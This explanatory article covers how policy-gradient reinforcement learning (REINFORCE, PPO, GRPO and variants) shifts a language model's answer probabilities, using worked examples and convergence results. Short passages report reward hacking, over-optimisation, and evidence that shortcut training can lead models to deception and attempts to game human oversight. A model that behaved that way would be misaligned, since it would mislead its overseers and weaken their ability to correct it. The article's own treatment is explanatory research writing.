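# How policy-gradient training changes what a language model does

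## What policy-gradient methods are and where they are used

Policy-gradient methods are a family of algorithms for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to raise a numerical score. The system picks its actions at random, according to probabilities that a neural network computes. After each batch of attempts, the algorithm adjusts the network so that actions followed by a high score become more likely and the others less likely. The methods go back to the late 1980s. In the 2020s, developers began using them to turn language models, which by themselves only continue a text, into assistants that follow instructions and, more recently, into agents that write and run software.

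### Basic terms

Suppose a commuter tosses a weighted coin each morning to choose a route to work, with a 60% chance of taking the motorway and a 40% chance of driving through the town. Taking the motorway is an *action*, and the probabilities of the next action are the commuter's *policy*. The whole trip is a *rollout*, one complete attempt under the policy. The *reward* is a number that scores the trip, such as 60 minus its length in minutes. To judge whether a trip was quick or slow, the commuter compares its reward with a *baseline*, such as the average reward from recent trips. The reward minus the baseline is the *advantage*. The commuter then makes the chosen route slightly more likely if the advantage is positive and slightly less likely if it is negative.

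A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the network gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a *logit*, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Those probabilities are the model's policy. The action is the next token, or the whole answer if it is treated as a unit. For example, a model asked for 17 × 24 may write a few lines of working and end with 408, which is correct, or make a mistake and end with 398. Each attempt, including the working, is one rollout. A checking program gives a reward of 1 to answers that end in 408 and 0 to the rest. If the model succeeds half the time, the baseline is 0.5, so a right answer has an advantage of +0.5 and a wrong one has −0.5.

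A network's probabilities depend on its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, of which a large language model has billions. Training aims to raise the average reward over all the rollouts that the policy could produce. Each parameter has a slope, which is how fast that average would rise if the parameter increased slightly, and the gradient is the list of all these slopes. Gradient ascent changes every parameter by a small amount in proportion to its slope, then repeats the procedure from the new values. Because each step uses only the slopes at the current values, gradient ascent can stop at a local peak that is not the highest.

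### Learning from a score that has no slope

Most neural-network training differentiates the score directly. This is impossible when the score comes from running a program against a test suite, because the result is only pass or fail and the program's text can't change by arbitrarily small amounts.

Because the policy chooses its answers at random, the average reward changes smoothly with the answers' probabilities, even though the reward for any one answer is all or nothing. Suppose the policy gives the right answer to 17 × 24 with probability 0.30, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is then 0.30. If a small change in the parameters raises the probability to 0.31, the average reward rises to 0.31 too. The slopes of the probabilities can be calculated from the network, whose arithmetic is fully known. If the policy always gave its top-scoring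 answer, a small change in the parameters would either leave the answer alone or switch it to a different one, so the average reward would not change smoothly.

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the average update of the REINFORCE algorithm points in a direction that increases expected reward. The algorithm needs only the sampled output, its reward and the slope of the output's log-probability, so it works without any knowledge of how the reward is produced. Individual updates vary widely around the average, and *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) lists this high variance among the method's drawbacks. Subtracting a baseline from the reward can reduce the variance, and it leaves the average update unchanged as long as the baseline does not depend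 on the sampled output. Williams also assumed that the scoring rules stay fixed during training, but some recent training recipes change them.

The policy also explores through random sampling. An answer it never samples never receives a reward, so the update cannot directly favour it.

### Imitation and reward

Before policy-gradient training, language models are trained to imitate text. In pre-training, the algorithm adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of each actual next token in web pages and books. Supervised fine-tuning does the same with example answers. In both stages, the training text supplies the right token at every position, and the algorithm does not use the model's own attempts.

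When a model is trained with a reward, it makes attempts, and the training signal contains only how good they were, not the right answer. Developers therefore don't have to collect demonstrations, which Zhang and colleagues describe as hard to obtain in sufficient number and quality. The outcome also depends on what the model can already do. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, says in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that its reasoning model succeeded because the base model, pre-trained on mathematics and code, could already produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning could then pick out and strengthen the good ones.

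In a halfway method, developers sample rollouts, discard the failures and train the model to imitate the successes. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) contrasts this with policy-gradient updates, which also make failed rollouts less likely.

### Entropy and KL divergence

*Entropy* measures how spread out a policy's probabilities are. It is the sum of each probability multiplied by its natural logarithm, with the sign reversed. If a model answers a question yes or no with 50% probability each, the entropy is −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.5 ln 0.5) ≈ 0.69, the maximum for two outcomes. At 90% yes and 10% no, it is −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.33. At 99% and 1%, it is about 0.06, and at complete certainty it is zero.

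*KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the trained policy has moved from a *reference model*, the model as it was before this stage of training. It is the sum, over all outcomes, of the trained probability times the natural logarithm of the ratio of trained to reference probability. Identical policies have a divergence of zero. If the only outputs are "yes" and "no" and training raises the probability of "yes" from 50% to 90%, the divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37. The divergence is especially large when training makes a very rare output common. Raising "yes" from 1% to 50% gives about 1.61, more than four times as much.

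### From REINFORCE to GRPO

In the 1992 paper, Williams worked with small networks of randomly firing units, which all received the same single number from the environment. The paper also covers longer tasks, where one reward arrives at the end of an episode and every step shares it. This case matters for language models because the tokens of an answer share the answer's score in much the same way.

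REINFORCE was slow, and few people used it. In 1999 most researchers preferred methods that estimate how much reward each action will bring and then take the best one. A tiny change in an estimate can change which action these methods choose, and this had prevented anyone from proving that some of them converge. *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* kept the random policy, which changes only slightly when its parameters do, and added a learned estimate of value to reduce the noise. In it, Sutton, McAllester and colleagues gave a formula for the slope of expected reward, the policy gradient theorem. The formula has no term for how changing the policy changes the situations the system will meet, so one can estimate the slope from experience. They also proved that a version of the method converges to a local optimum.

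The next difficulty was step size, because a large update can make a policy much worse. Making several updates from one batch of rollouts also means that training is no longer *on-policy*, because the rollouts no longer come from the current version of the policy. In 2015, John Schulman and colleagues introduced trust region policy optimization, which limits the KL divergence between the policy before an update and the policy after it. Their 2017 method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), has a similar effect with less computation. Once an action's probability has moved by more than a set proportion in the direction indicated by its advantage, the action stops contributing to the update.

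Also in 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained policies on human judgements of behaviour, and in 2022 Ouyang and colleagues used the approach to make language models follow instructions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), "the recipe behind ChatGPT". Direct preference optimization, a popular alternative from 2023, trains on the human comparisons without sampling rollouts, so it is not a policy-gradient method.

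In 2024 researchers at DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO). PPO normally trains a second network to estimate the value used as its baseline. GRPO instead samples several answers to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline, which roughly halves memory needs according to *Self-Questioning Vision-Language Models* (2026). Sutton and colleagues had thought a learned value function was essential for fast learning, but a group average has proved good enough for language models.

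The method became widely known with DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. DeepSeek trained its forerunner, R1-Zero, with GRPO directly after pre-training, without first training it on demonstrations. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes two rewards, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning between the prescribed tags. During training, the model began to reflect on its earlier steps and try alternative approaches, but it also mixed languages and wrote text that was hard to read.

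### Human preferences and verifiable rewards

In RLHF, annotators compare pairs of answers, and developers train a separate network, the *reward model*, to predict which answer the annotators would prefer. The policy then trains on the reward model's score, minus a penalty for KL divergence from the reference model. In a common variant, another AI model compares the answers. A *verifiable reward* comes instead from an automatic check, such as a test suite for code or a known solution for a mathematics problem.

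Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) stress in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that these sources all replace the *true reward*, the quality the score is meant to measure, with a *proxy reward*, the score used in training. Each source misses different things. A reward model combines tone, accuracy, safety and much else into one number, which can rise because of features that merely tended to please annotators, such as an authoritative tone. A model trained with an AI judge inherits the judge's blind spots. An automatic check measures one property exactly and ignores the rest, so a lucky guess with invented reasoning earns the same reward as a sound derivation. These verifiable rewards are therefore the safer choice only when the property they check is most of what developers want.

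Recent recipes mix the two. For reasoning and agent tasks, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes rule-based rewards for the outcome, a penalty on length and a reward for keeping to one language. For general tasks, a language model grades each answer against criteria written for that prompt. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) drops conventional reward models. On tasks that are hard to check, the model being trained also grades the answers, and reinforcement learning improves both its grading and its answers. DeepSeek reports that this gives robust scoring with few human annotations. However, the scoring now changes while the policy trains on it, whereas Williams assumed it stayed fixed.

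### Use in current models

The share of computation used for policy-gradient training has grown quickly. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes DeepSeek's flagship model of December 2024, which used 2.788 million GPU hours in total. Only 5,000 of those, or about 0.2%, went to post-training, meaning everything after pre-training and the extension of the context length. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took 100,000 GPU hours, or 3.75% of the pre-training computation, according to *Predictable GRPO* (2026). A year after DeepSeek-V3, post-training for *DeepSeek-V3.2* used more than 10% as much computation as pre-training. Reinforcement learning accounts for only part of that, because the figure includes supervised stages, but the final model was trained with it for thousands of steps, and the agent training used more than 1,800 synthetic environments.

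The available figures for closed models are rates of growth. *Predictable GRPO* cites a more than tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning computation from OpenAI's reasoning model o1 to its successor o3, and a similar increase from xAI's Grok-3 to Grok-4.

Policy-gradient training is routine among openly documented models of 2026. *Kimi K2* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train an agent in real and simulated environments, and its successor, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), applies it to text and images together. For DeepSeek-V4, DeepSeek used GRPO to train specialist models in fields such as mathematics and coding, then merged more than ten of them into one. In the merging stage, the final model generates its own rollouts, and training moves its probabilities for each token towards those of the specialists. This stage replaced the mixed round of reinforcement learning used in V3.2, so much of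 the effect of rewards on V4 came indirectly, through the specialists.

### Changes that come with the training

When training goes well, the policy gives good answers more often. Its probabilities also tend to concentrate on fewer answers, so entropy falls and repeated sampling yields less variety. A fast fall towards zero is called *entropy collapse*, and it leaves the algorithm with little new to learn from. *Frontier Learning* (2026) uses a small KL penalty and a modified clipping rule to prevent this in its longest runs, which last 500 steps.

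Training also raises the probability of outputs that exploit flaws in the reward. *Reward hacking* means earning reward by exploiting a flaw in how it is computed instead of doing the task as intended. *Over-optimisation* is the stage at which the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward falls. The training system in *AgentOmnia* (2026), a project to build general-purpose agents, includes a component that searches rollouts for signs of reward hacking.

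Training can also make a trait more common when the reward does not measure it. A *trait* is any measurable property of a model's outputs or internal activity. In a mild example, R1-Zero mixed languages even though its rewards covered only correctness and format. More seriously, Wang and colleagues review evidence that training on shortcuts that look harmless can lead to deception and attempts to game human oversight.

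## How one reward changes the probabilities of answers

The average reward covers every answer the policy could give, and a language model has too many possible answers to list. Policy-gradient methods therefore use algebra to estimate the slope of the average from a few sampled answers.

### Deriving the update

Let p(a) be the probability that the policy gives answer a to a prompt, and r(a) the reward for that answer. The expected reward J is a sum over all possible answers:

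J = Σ p(a) r(a)

A change in the parameters alters the probabilities but not the rewards. Writing ∇ for the gradient,

∇J = Σ r(a) ∇p(a)

Sampling can't estimate this sum directly, because its terms lack the factor p(a) that would make it an average over the policy's own answers. The logarithm supplies that factor. The gradient of log p(a) is ∇p(a) divided by p(a), so ∇p(a) equals p(a) ∇log p(a), and

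∇J = Σ p(a) r(a) ∇log p(a)

The right-hand side is the expected value of r(a) ∇log p(a) when the policy picks the answer a. The algorithm can therefore sample an answer, multiply the gradient of its log-probability by its reward and by a small number called the *step size*, and add the result to the parameters. This is Williams's REINFORCE update.

The effect on the probabilities is easiest to see in a simplified policy that has one adjustable logit for each whole answer. Under the softmax function, the log-probability of answer a rises with a's own logit at the rate 1 − p(a), and it falls with the logit of any other answer b at the rate p(b). Per unit of step size, an update on a sampled answer a therefore changes a's logit by r(a)(1 − p(a)) and the logit of every other answer b by −r(a) p(b). Averaging over the answers that the policy might sample gives

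expected change in b's logit = p(b) × (r(b) − J)

On average, an answer's logit rises if the reward is above the mean and falls if the reward is below it. The size of the change also depends on how often the policy already gives the answer. In a real language model, the logits belong to tokens and all answers share the same parameters, so an update on one answer also changes the probabilities of similar answers. The simplified policy leaves this out to isolate the effect of the reward.

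### An example with three answers

Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers. A is acceptable, with probability 0.90 and reward 0.5. B is poor, with probability 0.09 and reward 0.2. C is excellent, with probability 0.01 and reward 1.0. The mean reward is 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.09 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 1.0 = 0.478.

| Answer | Probability | Reward | Reward minus mean | Expected change in logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
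| A | 0.90 | 0.5 | +0.022 | +0.0198 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.2 | −0.278 | −0.0250 |
| C | 0.01 | 1.0 | +0.522 | +0.0052 |

C's reward is far above the mean and A's is barely above it. Even so, A's logit rises almost four times as fast as C's, because the policy gives A 90 times as often as C.

A single update can differ greatly from this average. Suppose the policy samples B. Without a baseline, B's logit rises by 0.2 × (1 − 0.09) = 0.182 per unit of step size, while A's falls by 0.180 and C's by 0.002. B becomes more likely, even though it is the worst answer, because its reward is positive. With the mean reward as the baseline, B's advantage is 0.2 − 0.478 = −0.278, so its logit falls by 0.253, while A's rises by 0.250 and C's by 0.003.

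The expected update is still the same with or without a baseline. Without one, B's logit falls by 0.045 when the policy samples A, rises by 0.182 when it samples B, and falls by 0.090 when it samples C. Weighting these changes by the answers' probabilities, 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, gives −0.0250, as in the table. In general, a baseline b subtracts b Σ p(a) ∇log p(a) from the expected update. That sum equals Σ ∇p(a), the gradient of the total probability, which is zero because the total is always one. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the same proof token by token. There the baseline may depend on the question and earlier tokens, but not on the token the policy is about to choose.

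The baseline changes the noise. Using the mean reward as the baseline reduces the sum of the variances of the three logit changes by 43%, from 0.0269 without a baseline to 0.0153. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) describes the expected reward as the baseline that minimises variance. That is a good rule of thumb but not exact, since a baseline of 0.31 would reduce the total in this example to 0.0099.

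### The multipliers in REINFORCE, RLOO, PPO and GRPO

The main algorithms all multiply the gradient of the answer's log-probability by an estimate of how good the answer was. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) lists the algorithms' formulas side by side. The last column of the table below gives the multiplier for B when the policy samples a group of four answers, A, A, A and B.

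| Method | Multiplier | Value for B |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, no baseline | reward | +0.2 |
| REINFORCE, mean reward as baseline | reward − 0.478 | −0.278 |
| RLOO | reward − average reward of the other answers in the group | −0.3 |
| PPO | advantage at each token, estimated with a value network | depends on the network |
| GRPO | (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation | −1.73 |

RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) leaves an answer's own reward out of the baseline, because a baseline must not depend on the answer it is compared with. GRPO's group average includes that reward, but this only shortens the step. Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that in a group of G answers, the reward minus the group average is exactly (G − 1)/G times the RLOO advantage. For B, it is −0.225, three quarters of the RLOO advantage of −0.3.

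GRPO's division by the standard deviation has a larger effect because it removes the size of the gap between rewards. In any group with three equal rewards and one lower one, the lowest gets a multiplier of −1.73, so B would get the same penalty if its reward were 0.49 instead of 0.2.

PPO's value network predicts, at each token, the reward the model will eventually receive. The advantage of a token depends on how the prediction changes after it. Suppose a model is working out 17 × 24 and the predicted chance of success is 0.5. If it then wrongly writes 17 × 4 = 58 and the prediction drops to 0.1, that step gets an advantage of about −0.4, while an earlier correct step that left the prediction unchanged gets about zero. If the network's predictions are inaccurate, the advantages will be too. Both PPO and GRPO multiply each token's advantage by the ratio of the token's new probability to its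 old one, and their clipping applies to this ratio.

### Length and difficulty biases in GRPO

GRPO divides each answer's contribution to the update by the number of tokens in the answer. Liu and colleagues showed that this creates a length bias. If a wrong answer has an advantage of −1, each token gets a weight of −0.01 in a 100-token answer but only −0.001 in a 1,000-token answer. Long wrong answers are therefore penalized less per token than short ones. Correct answers are reinforced more per token when they are short.

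This bias may partly explain why R1-Zero's answers grew steadily longer during training, which many researchers took as a sign of developing reasoning. To test how much the bias contributes, Liu and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics questions, once with GRPO and once with Dr. GRPO, a corrected version that drops the divisions by length and by standard deviation. Answers lengthened in both runs as the reward rose, so the bias does not explain all of the growth. But with GRPO they kept lengthening after the reward gains had slowed, and wrong answers on test questions were much longer than with Dr. GRPO. The researchers also found the division by length in five popular open-source implementations of PPO, although PPO's objective does not contain it. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) likewise traces much of the lengthening to training on incorrect answers.

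Dividing by the standard deviation causes a difficulty bias, which gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong. Bay and Yearick calculate the size of this bias for rewards of 1 and 0. If k answers in a group of G are correct, the standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G. GRPO's update for that prompt is the standard deviation times the difference between the average log-probability gradients of the correct and the wrong answers. Dr. GRPO, which omits the division, multiplies the same difference by the square of the standard deviation. For a group of eight, the standard deviation is 0.5 when four answers are correct and 0.33 when one is. Both methods give the most weight to evenly split groups, but the group with four correct answers gets 1.5 times the weight of the group with one under GRPO, and 2.3 times under Dr. GRPO.

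Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, which GRPO does and Dr. GRPO does not, can be useful. Bay and Yearick simulated 6,000 prompts, each with a single adjustable parameter. On the quarter of prompts that were hardest at the start, GRPO raised the success rate to 99%, compared with 88% for Dr. GRPO. The simulation did not involve a language model, though. When Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters for *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, they found that dividing by the standard deviation added little.

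A group in which every answer earns the same reward produces no update. In the three-answer example, a group of four consists entirely of A's 66% of the time. Using the recorded success rates of Llama-3.1-8B on 215,608 mathematics problems, Bay and Yearick estimated that 44% of the problems would produce no update with groups of eight, and 17% with groups of 64. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards groups whose rewards are all equal and samples replacements.

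### One score for every token

The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so a single advantage for the answer multiplies the gradient of every token in it. Suppose a model working out 17 × 24 remarks that 17 is a prime number, then calculates correctly and writes 408. If the advantage is +0.5, training multiplies the gradients of the tokens in both the irrelevant remark and the calculation by 0.5. Mishra and colleagues prove that GRPO applies the same multiplier to every token in an answer whenever the only reward comes at the end. GRPO compares whole rollouts, and the comparison doesn't show which part of a rollout led to success.

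If the remark makes no difference to the result, rollouts that contain it and rollouts in which the model writes something else at that point push its probability in opposite directions, and over many samples these pushes cancel. But training uses only a few rollouts per prompt, so they may not cancel. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) treats the advantage as the sum of every token's contribution. For any one token, the other tokens' contributions are noise, which in a long answer can be much larger than the token's own contribution.

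The softmax function limits how much a reward changes tokens that the model was almost certain to write. Training changes the logit of a token with a probability of 0.99 by only 0.01 times the advantage, compared with 0.7 times for a token with a probability of 0.3. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, point out that this protects ordinary grammar when it appears in wrong answers. Habits that the model shows only some of the time don't get this protection, and training can spread a habit that tends to accompany high rewards. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) rewarded a small model only for correct answers, but it also learned to follow users' hints, including wrong ones, when the hints in training were right often enough.

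The problem is worse for agents that take many steps, because one score may cover hundreds of decisions. *DRACO* (2026) keeps GRPO's reward and normalisation but replaces the single advantage with a separate one for each step. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of such methods, describes others that weight tokens by their influence on the outcome or compare related rollouts to judge an individual choice. According to the survey, how well a method assigns credit still depends on the verifier and on how the method generates the alternatives it compares.

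Some tasks also give rewards at intermediate steps. GRPO's multiplier for a late action then includes rewards that arrived before the action. These earlier rewards add noise to the update but don't change its average direction. A later action can't affect them, so they drop out of the expected update for the same reason that a baseline does. They do distort the estimated advantage of a single action, which Mishra and colleagues call a bias that grows with the number of steps.

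### Copying only the good answers

In *reward-weighted imitation*, the model learns to copy each of its sampled answers with a weight equal to that answer's reward. Rejection sampling, which keeps only the successful answers, is the special case in which successes have weight 1 and failures have weight 0. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) notes that rejection sampling can also be viewed as REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0.

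For a single step on fresh samples, reward-weighted imitation is the same as REINFORCE without a baseline. B's logit therefore still falls by 0.0250 on average, but only because the policy also imitates A and C, which lowers B's logit. Imitating a sample of B never lowers B's logit, whereas a sample of B always does so when a baseline is used.

The methods diverge when training continues on the same batch until the policy matches the weighted samples. With unlimited samples, each answer's new probability would be its old one times its reward divided by the mean reward. A would move to 0.941, B to 0.038 and C, the excellent answer, to 0.021, which is more than double its old probability. But real batches are small. Eight samples miss C 92% of the time, and a model that closely fits a batch without C will push C's probability towards zero even though C never received a low score.

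Despite this weakness, copying successes works well in practice. Xiong and colleagues compared several methods on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 mathematics model that averaged 23.6% on three benchmarks before training. Plain rejection sampling raised the average to 52.3%, close to PPO's 52.5%. Adding PPO's probability ratio and clipping to rejection sampling raised it to 56.1%, against 56.3% for GRPO. This version improved faster than GRPO at first, but it slowed after about 100 iterations as the model's entropy fell, and GRPO overtook it.

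### What negative updates contribute

Zhu and colleagues trained the same kind of Qwen model either only on its correct answers, making them more likely, or only on its wrong answers, making them less likely. The table gives the share of MATH benchmark problems for which the model produced at least one correct answer.

| Training | In 1 attempt | In 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% |
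| Correct answers only | 74.1% | 91.2% |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7% | 96.9% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% |

Training with penalties alone achieved nearly all of GRPO's gain in single-attempt accuracy, without directly reinforcing correct answers. The three-answer example suggests how. When a penalty lowered B's logit by 0.253, A's rose by 0.250 and C's by only 0.003. The probability taken from a bad answer goes mostly to answers that were already likely. This helps when the next most likely answers are good, as they often are for a model trained on a lot of mathematics, but it does little to promote a rare good answer.

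Zhu and colleagues then kept the positive updates but gave them a tenth of their usual weight. The model trained this way solved 56.7% of the AIME 2025 competition problems within 256 attempts, while the model trained with GRPO solved 50.0%, a difference of only two problems out of 30. On MATH, the two models' single-attempt scores were within 0.3 points of each other.

Later experiments showed that whether penalties alone work depends on the model. Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, repeated the comparison on three models. On a Qwen mathematics model, either kind of update alone raised the reward, though less than the two together. On a model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, either kind alone damaged performance. A general-purpose base model, Qwen3-8B-Base, began to guess results without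 working them out when it was trained only on correct answers. Training it only on wrong answers eventually produced garbled text, because the penalties kept moving probability away from likely tokens and towards irrelevant ones. On the Qwen mathematics model, giving positive advantages half the weight of negative ones produced the best validation results of the balances tested.

GRPO's length bias might have distorted such comparisons, since it favours short answers in positive-only training and long ones in negative-only training. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) checked this with the length-corrected version of GRPO and found the same performance trends.

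Penalties seem least useful when every answer sampled for a question is wrong, because the group contains no better answer. In Xiong and colleagues' experiments on the Llama model, plain REINFORCE gave wrong answers a reward of −1, and removing the all-wrong groups improved REINFORCE more than any other single change. They conclude that GRPO's main advantage over REINFORCE is that it ignores such groups. That can't be the whole explanation, because subtracting the group average also gives every answer in an all-wrong group an advantage of zero, yet this change alone did not improve the reward in the same experiments.

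Negative updates are also useful when a check can detect failures but can't confirm success. For example, a program can pass a few tests and still have bugs. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) found that among Qwen3-4B's programs that passed the public tests, 21% were wrong on one set of programming problems and 65% on another. GRPO makes all of these faulty programs more likely. The paper's method only lowers the probability of answers that fail. It weights each penalty by the share of answers in the group that passed, so a group in which every answer failed has no effect. It also weakens the penalty once an answer has become much less likely than under the reference model.

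Across five code, logic and mathematics benchmarks, the model solved an average of 52.9% of problems within 16 attempts after training with this negative-only method, compared with 48.9% after GRPO and 46.9% before training. The method had a similar average advantage over GRPO on a larger model, Qwen3-8B, but GRPO was ahead on the mathematics benchmark, 77.0% to 76.5%. On that benchmark, the model checked its own answers and identified only 9% of the wrong ones, so the negative-only method had few failures to learn from.

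## How the probabilities move over a whole training run

A training run repeats the update hundreds or thousands of times, and each update starts from the probabilities the previous one produced. Answers that are already common get larger updates on average, so an answer with a small early lead can become nearly certain. An excellent answer that starts rare may take a very long time to catch up.

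### Why the best answer can become rarer at first

In the three-answer example, A is acceptable (probability 0.90, reward 0.5), B is poor (0.09 and 0.2) and C is excellent (0.01 and 1.0). The average update raises C's logit by 0.0052 per unit of step size, yet C becomes less likely. The softmax function compares each logit with the others, so an answer gains probability only if its logit rises by more than the average, weighted by the answers' probabilities. Here that average is

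0.90 × 0.0198 − 0.09 × 0.0250 + 0.01 × 0.0052 = 0.0156

Subtracting it from each answer's logit change gives the change in that answer's log-probability, which is +0.0042 for A, −0.0406 for B and −0.0104 for C. At this stage, training mostly moves probability from B to A, and C becomes less likely even though it has the highest reward.

C's probability recovers later. Suppose we apply the average update in very small steps and measure time as the step size multiplied by the number of updates. C's probability falls from 1% to about 0.83% over the first 48 units of time. By then B's probability has fallen to about 3%, and C's begins to rise. Once B's probability drops below five-thirds of C's, A's reward is below the mean, so A's logit starts to fall too.

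### The natural gradient and the replicator equation

The *natural gradient* measures the size of a step by how far the probabilities move, rather than by how far the parameters move, as plain gradient ascent does. In the simplified policy with one logit per answer, this removes the factor p(b) from the update, so each logit changes by its answer's reward minus the mean reward. The log-probabilities of A, B and C now change by +0.022, −0.278 and +0.522, and C's rises fastest no matter how rare C is.

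In terms of probabilities, the natural gradient follows the equation

dp(b)/dt = p(b) × (r(b) − J)

This is the *replicator equation* of evolutionary game theory, which describes how the mix of types in a population changes. Each type's share grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population's average, so types with above-average payoffs become more common. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) compares this equation with the one for plain policy gradients. The policy-gradient equation multiplies each answer's advantage by an extra factor of the answer's own probability, which holds C back.

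The factor also slows a policy's response when rewards change. Hennes and colleagues showed this with matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if both choose the same side of a coin. The opponent played heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. The learner also had a third option, which always forfeited the round. The researchers measured *regret*, how much more total reward the best single choice in hindsight would have earned than the learner did. Under the plain gradient, regret grew in proportion to the length of the game. Under Hedge, an algorithm whose continuous-time version is the replicator equation, it stayed constant. When the opponent switched, the plain-gradient learner rarely played tails, so the logit for tails rose slowly even though tails had become the best choice.

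### How long a rare answer takes to catch up

Suppose a prompt has only a mediocre answer, with reward 0.5, and a best answer, with reward 1.0 and probability p. The mean reward is 0.5 + 0.5p. Under the plain gradient, the best answer's logit rises at the rate 0.5p(1 − p) and the mediocre answer's logit falls at the same rate, so the gap between them grows at the rate p(1 − p). The softmax function turns a change in this gap into a change in p that is p(1 − p) times as large. Therefore

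dp/dt = p²(1 − p)²

Integrating 1/(p²(1 − p)²) from the starting probability p₀ to one half gives the waiting time:

1/p₀ − 1/(1 − p₀) + 2 ln((1 − p₀)/p₀)

From a starting probability of 0.01, the time is 100 − 1.0 + 9.2, or about 108 units. From 0.0001, it is about 10,000. The first term dominates, so if the best answer starts out ten times rarer, training takes roughly ten times as long.

Under the natural gradient, the gap between the logits grows at a rate of 0.5 whatever the value of p, so the waiting time is 2 ln((1 − p₀)/p₀). This is about 9 units when p₀ is 0.01 and 18 when p₀ is 0.0001. Making the answer ten times rarer adds only about 4.6 units.

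GRPO divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is 0.5√(p(1 − p)) for a very large group. The same calculation then gives a waiting time of (1 − 2p₀)/√(p₀(1 − p₀)).

| Starting probability | Plain gradient | With GRPO's division | Natural gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 108 | 10 | 9 |
| 0.0001 | 10,017 | 100 | 18 |

The methods use different step sizes in practice, so comparing the two rows within each column is more useful than comparing the columns. Making the starting probability 100 times smaller multiplies the wait by 93 under the plain gradient, by 10 with GRPO's division and by 2 under the natural gradient. The calculation uses average updates, which real training only approximates. For example, with groups of eight, an answer with a probability of 0.0001 turns up in about one group in 1,250.

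### What the convergence theorems guarantee

The plain gradient does eventually find the best answer in some simple settings. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, proved this for a policy with a separate logit for every action, rewards between 0 and 1, and exact average updates instead of sampled ones. After t updates with a step size of 0.4, the expected reward falls short of the best possible reward by at most

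5/(c²t)

where c is the lowest probability that the best action has at any point in the run. If the policy starts with equal probabilities for K actions, c is at least 1/K. They also proved that convergence can't be faster than 1/t. After enough updates, the shortfall is at least Δ²/(6t), where Δ is the difference between the best and second-best rewards. The two-answer example is slow at the end for the same reason as at the start, since p²(1 − p)² has the same value at 0.99 as at 0.01. Raising the best answer from 50% to 99% takes another 108 units of time.

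The bound is weak when c is small, and c depends heavily on the starting policy. Mei and colleagues illustrated this with three actions that had rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. When the actions started with probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, the policy was close to optimal after 100 updates. They then swapped the first two probabilities, and the policy moved towards the second-best action and took more than 7,000 updates to leave it.

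Training can be far slower on tasks with many steps. In *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2021) constructed a task with at most three actions in each situation. The policy started with equal probabilities, every situation was equally likely as a starting point, and the updates were exact. Even so, the number of updates needed to get within 0.07 of the best average reward grew faster than exponentially with the task's effective length. The task is a chain in which learning the right action in one situation depends on having learned it in others. If one situation takes *n* updates to learn, the situation two places later takes at least roughly *n*^1.5. For example, if the first takes 1,000 updates, the third takes at least about 32,000 and the fifth at least about 5.6 million.

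Li and colleagues' result shows that fast convergence isn't guaranteed in general, but they built the task to be as hard as possible, so the result doesn't predict how long an ordinary task takes. The survey *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) explains that progress is slow when the best action's probability is close to zero, as in the two-answer calculation. One remedy it describes is to add a penalty that grows steeply as any action's probability approaches zero.

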